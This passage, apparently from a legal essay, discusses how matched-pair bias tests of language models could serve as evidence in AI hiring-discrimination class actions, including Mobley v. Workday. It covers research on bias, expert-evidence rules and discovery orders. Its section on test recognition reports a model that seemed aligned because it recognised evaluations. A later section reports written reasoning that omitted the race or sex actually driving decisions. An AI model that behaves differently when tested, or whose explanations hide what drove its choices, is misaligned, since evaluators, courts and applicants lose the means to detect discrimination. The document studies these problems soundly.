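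Bone and colleagues measure the two kinds of consistency separately. They test whether different models share a bias by comparing how each model's choices change when a candidate's race, sex or age changes. They test whether the models agree for other reasons by averaging each model's choices over all the demographic versions of a candidate and comparing the averages across models. Models might agree closely on this second measure because they all prefer the better-qualified candidate.

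### What each side's expert should report

No court has set a minimum share of settings that must point the same way, or a maximum for the variation between them. The standard proposed here is an inference from the statistics and the class-action rulings, not existing law. An expert who says that a model has a common tendency should report:

1. The list from which she drew the settings, how she drew them, and the result for every setting she tested, including any she left out of the analysis.
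2. The version, instructions, cut-off and degree of randomness in each setting, with the records that show they match what graded the class.
3. The pairs themselves, the evidence that the model picked up the intended signal, and the results of a harmless change and a planted bias.
4. The gap and sampling error in each setting, and the mean and between-setting variation, with the uncertainty of both.
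5. The share of settings, and of class members, with a gap in each direction, using calibrated estimates as well as the bell curve.
6. Any recorded characteristic that separates the exceptions from the rest, and whether she chose it before or after seeing the results.

She should also report how much the results depend on the exact wording of the test applications. When *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) generated new wordings for nine concepts in a hiring test, the estimates typically moved by about 0.6 points and never changed direction. A shift of that size would matter little for a gap of 4 points but could erase a gap of half a point.

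A defendant's expert who argues that customers' settings differ should have to name a specific difference, rerun the pairs to show that this difference removes or reverses the gap, and say how many class members it affects. If she reports no gap, she should state the smallest gap her test could have detected. Plaintiffs still have the burden of proof, but a vendor that refuses access to a setting should not be able to rely on an untested claim that the setting is different.

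A fixed threshold, such as 95% of settings, would be easy to apply but would imply more precision than most samples can support. Even if the true gap disadvantaged older applicants in all 40 of an expert's randomly chosen settings, up to 7% of the vendor's other settings could be exceptions by the arithmetic used for the *Duran* sample, unless one relies on the bell-curve assumption. A judge would do better to ask what range is plausible for the share of settings with the gap, and whether the exceptions can be identified from the employer's or vendor's records so that the class can leave them out.

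## What published tests show, and whether they speak for deployed models

Since 2024, researchers have run many matched-pair tests on language models, mostly using models anyone can download or rent and instructions the researchers wrote themselves. The results show how stable a model's dispositions usually are across settings. They are much weaker evidence of how the system that graded a particular group of applicants behaved, which is what plaintiffs have to prove.

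### Hiring bias that depends on the instructions

Early audits of race and sex bias contradicted one another. Gaebler and colleagues, among others, found that models favored women and minority applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that other researchers, who also had models judge one application at a time, found penalties against minority applicants. According to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, one audit found extensive racial and gender bias in a version of ChatGPT, while another found none in the same version.

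In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An and colleagues put randomly chosen names on about 361,000 résumés and had OpenAI's GPT score each one from 0 to 100. Women scored slightly higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men scored slightly lower. At some cut-offs, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by one or two percentage points. The pattern held across jobs, which would help plaintiffs, but a class of all Black applicants might include both men the model marked down and women it marked up.

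*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that bias can depend heavily on the instructions. Karvonen and Marks gave models 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the names to signal race and sex, and asked whether to interview each applicant. They also told the models, in one of four ways, not to discriminate. With little other information, the gaps between groups were close to zero. Adding details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, widened the gaps. One Mistral model's racial gap rose from 2 percentage points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

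Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. This was true with all three companies the researchers tried, and removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference. The size of the gap was much harder to predict. The gap disappeared when commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, and came back when the instructions told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

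The constant direction of the gap would help a class. But plaintiffs would have to exclude the settings with no gap, and Karvonen and Marks found no reliable way to identify them from the instructions, so an expert would have to test each combination that employers used.

These gaps would give White and male applicants a claim. Title VII protects them on the same terms as anyone else, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). But the results don't help the *Mobley* plaintiffs, who allege harm to Black applicants and women. When Karvonen and Marks added alumni affiliations to anonymous résumés, the models favored applicants connected with Morehouse or Howard over those connected with Georgetown or Emory. Derek Mobley's own résumé lists Morehouse. Workday's software may behave differently.

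The most useful result for plaintiffs may come from an experiment on the models' internal activity. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of simple invented scenarios to locate patterns of activity that corresponded to race and sex. When they neutralized those patterns in four open models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every realistic setting, including those where a college was the only hint of race. This suggests that the gaps, though they varied with the instructions, depended on the same internal representation each time. That is closer to the "glue" the Supreme Court wanted in *Dukes* than a series of similar averages would be. But it doesn't show that a model used the representation in the same way everywhere, and an expert could repeat the experiment only with access to the model's weights.

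Newer models may have less of this bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple testing. The gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, and the data made a gap much larger than half a point unlikely.

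But Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models minimal instructions, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias under those conditions, so the two studies don't conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran also built each field's test from only 12 basic applications. Neither study shows how a 2026 model behaves once an employer has added its own text to the prompt.

### Ten models that marked older applicants down

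The evidence on age is better for plaintiffs. Bone and colleagues tested ten open models from developers in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each model made 121,600 choices between two candidates. After post-training, in which a developer teaches a raw model to follow instructions and answer well, all ten models chose a candidate less often if the graduation date suggested someone over 45. The drop ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

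All ten models showed a drop, which is good evidence that models of this kind tend to disfavor older applicants. But the largest drop was more than ten times the smallest, so an expert couldn't apply a mid-range figure to a vendor's model. Each figure is also an average over 76 occupations, and the model might have favored older people in some of them. The researchers used short profiles built from labor-market data instead of full résumés, and every model worked under the same instructions. Employers' instructions vary, and the results of Karvonen and Marks suggest that this matters.

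### Different models with the same mistakes

If different models behave alike, plaintiffs might be able to combine several products in one class. This would help the plaintiffs in *Mobley*, which involves three features that two companies built.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that the mistakes of more than 350 models overlap a great deal. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and checked some of these ratings against ratings they made themselves. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*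 (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models had probably seen some of the answers in training.

This can hurt applicants badly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Bone and colleagues found that 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones would probably be rejected by at least nine of their ten models.

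But most of the similarity between models is unrelated to protected groups. Bone and colleagues found that post-training raised the average correlation between two models' overall choices by 0.377, but the correlation between their demographic biases by only 0.092. Some biases also vary widely across leading models. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) cites an audit in which the rate of bias by social class ranged from 0.4% to 33.8%.

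So the *Mobley* plaintiffs could use these studies to argue for testing whether Workday's three features disfavor the same people, but they would still have to run the tests.

### Rewording a question and changing the task

A model's answers are fairly stable when the request stays the same. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) audited JEV, a model that makes decisions instead of writing text, on 572 CVs and 11 job descriptions. JEV's answers varied less from run to run than those of leading generative models, at as little as a sixty-seventh of the cost, but names still produced small biases. Employers will probably like a cheap, consistent model, but its biases, however small, would also be consistent.

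Consistency can also make a small bias look huge, because researchers often calculate effect size by dividing the gap between two groups by the typical spread of scores within them. If nearly all of a group's scores fall within a point or two of one another, a gap of two points out of 100 can produce an effect size of 2. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, gives this as a partial explanation for its effect sizes above 2. An expert should therefore report the gap in points as well.

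Rewording a question changes the answers a little more than repeating it does. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models on 40 statements. A model changed its choice at least once on 10.5% of the statements across three equivalent wordings, compared with 6.25% when asked the identical question three times. With only eight models, the difference could be due to chance. Rewording also seldom reverses a tendency. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models decided moral dilemmas after learning the race or sex of someone involved. In 16 of 18 combinations of model and wording, this information turned the decision against that person more often than in their favor.

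Changing the task has a larger effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices, either between countries ("which has better vibes?") or between good or bad outcomes. Some choices were part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and others came with no other task. A model's choices among countries differed significantly between any two tasks 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. The models' broad priorities among outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

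*PTCBENCH* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality tests. Models gave stable answers under neutral conditions, but the answers shifted when the researchers described a location or an event. The shifts were largest in agent systems, which carry out tasks in several steps. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a study of dozens of models, proposes attributing a trait to a model only if it reappears across different questions, framings and tasks, a strict test that most of the apparent profiles failed.

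Developers find the same narrowness when they try to change a model on purpose. Writing for a research team at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A vendor's proof that it trained a model to be fair is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in an employer's system. For the same reason, bias that a plaintiff finds in one context is weak evidence of bias in another.

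The way a test signals race or sex can also change the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several signals and used the direction that most of them showed. A test with only one signal showed the opposite direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. An expert who used only names could therefore get the direction wrong for class members who reveal their race in some other way.

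None of this rules out class actions, because a disposition only needs to be as broad as the class. If one version of a model graded all of an employer's applicants under the same instructions, the applicants don't have to show that it would behave the same way when writing a video script. A nationwide class has to show that the tendency holds despite every difference between employers, and the published research gives little reason to assume that it does.

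### Models that recognize a test

Testing the right model under the right instructions still shows only how it behaves in a test. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discussed Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had looked fully aligned in Anthropic's tests because it recognized them as tests.

It is also hard to measure whether models recognize a test. Models almost never volunteered that Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised tests were about fairness, but when the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, models identified 70% of the tests as fairness tests. They also identified 74% of similar requests with no demographic comparison as fairness tests, so the list itself seems to have led them to that answer.

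If models behave better when they notice a test, a test that finds no bias is weak evidence for the defendant, and one that finds bias is stronger evidence for the plaintiffs. But a model that recognizes a test might also overcorrect and favor the group it thinks the test is about, so recognition can distort results in ways other than hiding discrimination against the plaintiffs. Real applications largely avoid the problem because they look like the model's ordinary work.

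### Retired versions, lost logs and unknown ages

Many published results already concern old models. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet have had several successors since Karvonen and Marks tested them, while the *Mobley* collective goes back to September 2020. An expert also cannot assume that a model keeps its predecessor's biases. In the study by Bone and colleagues, IBM's Granite 4 showed no age gap before post-training and a 10-point gap against older candidates afterward. Post-training also changed a 6.5-point gap against Black candidates to a 1-point gap in their favor.

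Vendors can archive a model they built, but many rent one from a developer that may later withdraw it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Having the weights helps, but an expert also needs the rest of the deployed system, such as its instructions and settings.

Logs can fill some of these gaps if the vendor kept the inputs, the grades and the version number. The model's written explanation for each grade is far less useful as evidence. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Such reasoning may become even less informative, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its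 reasoning down.

Federal rules require employers to keep job applications for only one year unless someone files a charge. Once a company can foresee a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data. If it doesn't and the lost data can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order a remedy for the harm. But unless the company meant to deprive the other side of the data, the judge can't tell a jury to presume it was unfavorable to the company. A vendor that routinely deleted an old model before anyone complained would probably face no penalty, and the applicants would still have to prove their case.

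Employers often don't know applicants' ages or races either. An expert can estimate them, for instance from work histories or surnames, but will make some mistakes, which usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose one in ten of the people she labels older is really younger, and one in ten she labels younger is really older. If the mistakes are random, a true gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.2. The people who joined the *Mobley* collective can state their ages, but the expert would still need younger applicants to compare them with.

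### Fresh tests, replays and records of outcomes

An expert can avoid some of these problems by replaying stored applications. She takes real applicants' files, changes the graduation year, and runs both versions through the system that graded the originals. This combines the control of an experiment with the variety of real applications.

| | Fresh test on invented applications | Replay of stored applications | Records of real outcomes |
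|---|---|---|---|
| Best at showing | Whether the model responds to a signal of age | How much the signal affected the actual class | Who got which grade, interview or job |
| Main weakness | Invented applications may differ from real ones, and the model may recognize them | The system may no longer exist in its original form | Other differences between the groups may explain a gap |
| Needs people's real ages? | No | Only to select the class | Yes, for both groups |
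| What plaintiffs need | Access to the system | Access to the system and the applications | Employers' records |

Suppose a new test with invented résumés, all of which list a graduation year, shows that an early year lowers an applicant's chance of a good grade by 4 percentage points. Only 60% of the real older applicants listed a year, so replaying their applications would show an average drop of about 2.4 points. The employers' records show that older applicants got good grades 7 points less often than younger applicants for the same jobs.

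These figures are consistent because they measure different things. The replay gives the best estimate of how graduation years affected this class. It also identifies the 40% who listed no year and have no claim on that ground. The remaining 4.6 points might come from other signs of age, which the expert can test in the same way, or from differences in qualifications, which the employer would raise in its defense.

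The expert should first rerun the applications unchanged and compare the new grades with the old ones, as she would to check whether two versions behave alike. A poor match would suggest that she has not rebuilt the system that graded the class.

Damages usually depend on what recruiters did with the grades, and a replay can't replace records of that. Records are weakest as proof that the model caused a gap, which the Wells Fargo borrowers needed to show. If the original system is gone, though, records may be the only evidence plaintiffs have.

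### What Rule 702 requires of an expert

Plaintiffs can present such tests at trial only if the tests satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. An expert must have enough data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the facts of the case. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that the expert more likely than not meets each requirement. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

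*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) shows how a sound study can fail this requirement. An electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumors after massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of this testimony because there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the experts' conclusion. The studies were evidence about PCBs, but not about their effect on an adult with a much smaller exposure.

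An expert couldn't prove that Workday's software marks older people down by citing Bone and colleagues, because their study covers ten models and nothing in it connects them with Workday's features. She could reasonably use the study to explain why she tested graduation years, to show that other researchers use her method, or to answer a claim that models never have such biases. Similarly, a vendor couldn't use Vohra and Ravikiran's result to clear its own system, since they warn that nothing in their study certifies any deployed system as fair.

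Courts disagree about how strictly to apply Rule 702, which sets the requirements for expert testimony, at class certification. The majority in *Dukes* doubted a trial judge's view that those requirements didn't apply at that stage. In *Lytle v. Nutramax Laboratories* (2024), a case about a joint supplement for dogs, the Ninth Circuit let buyers rely on a damages model that their expert had designed but not yet run. The *Mobley* plaintiffs might try to rely on a test of Workday's software that hasn't been run either. That would be harder to justify, because a damages model can assume that the buyers have a common claim, while the test would have to show that the applicants have one.

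### Whether Rule 707 would apply

A proposed Rule 707 would extend these requirements to some evidence from AI, to stop people from avoiding Rule 702 by presenting a program's conclusion without an expert. In an example reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

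After the public comment period on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 ended in February 2026, the advisory committee decided in May not to advance the rule, and in June its parent committee sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the committee's plan for an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

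The revised draft would hardly affect most tests of a grading model, even if it were in force. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, and plaintiffs would nearly always need an expert to explain a matched-pair test. Rule 702 already covers experts who use AI as a tool, for example to estimate applicants' ages.

The grades themselves are a different kind of evidence because they are part of the conduct the plaintiffs are suing over, much like a rejection letter. Plaintiffs who show that a model gave someone a C aren't asking the court to believe that she deserved it, so the grade shouldn't need to satisfy a rule about expert opinions. The draft rule could matter more to a defendant. If a human-resources manager testified that the vendor's own AI tool had checked the system and found no bias, the vendor would ordinarily need an expert to explain why the tool was reliable.

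The committee's draft note is useful even without the rule. It suggests that judges ask whether anyone has validated the AI in circumstances similar to the case, what records the AI keeps or deletes, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. A judge can already ask an expert nearly all of this under Rule 702.

### Orders for access

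Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information that its opponent controls. Judges have ordered access to both logs and software. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld an order in a copyright case requiring OpenAI to give news organizations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of a DNA-analysis program, under an order that protected the developer's secrets.

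The *Mobley* plaintiffs have twice failed to get Workday's customers' data. They could ask for a narrower order requiring Workday to run the plaintiffs' test applications through archived versions of its software, with the settings that employers used. Workday would return only the scores, so no applicant's file or trade secret would leave its servers.

Such an order would need safeguards. A neutral expert could confirm that the versions and settings match the logs, and could hide the matched pairs among ordinary applications so that Workday's engineers couldn't easily pick them out. If the employers agreed, the same procedure would work for replaying their stored applications.
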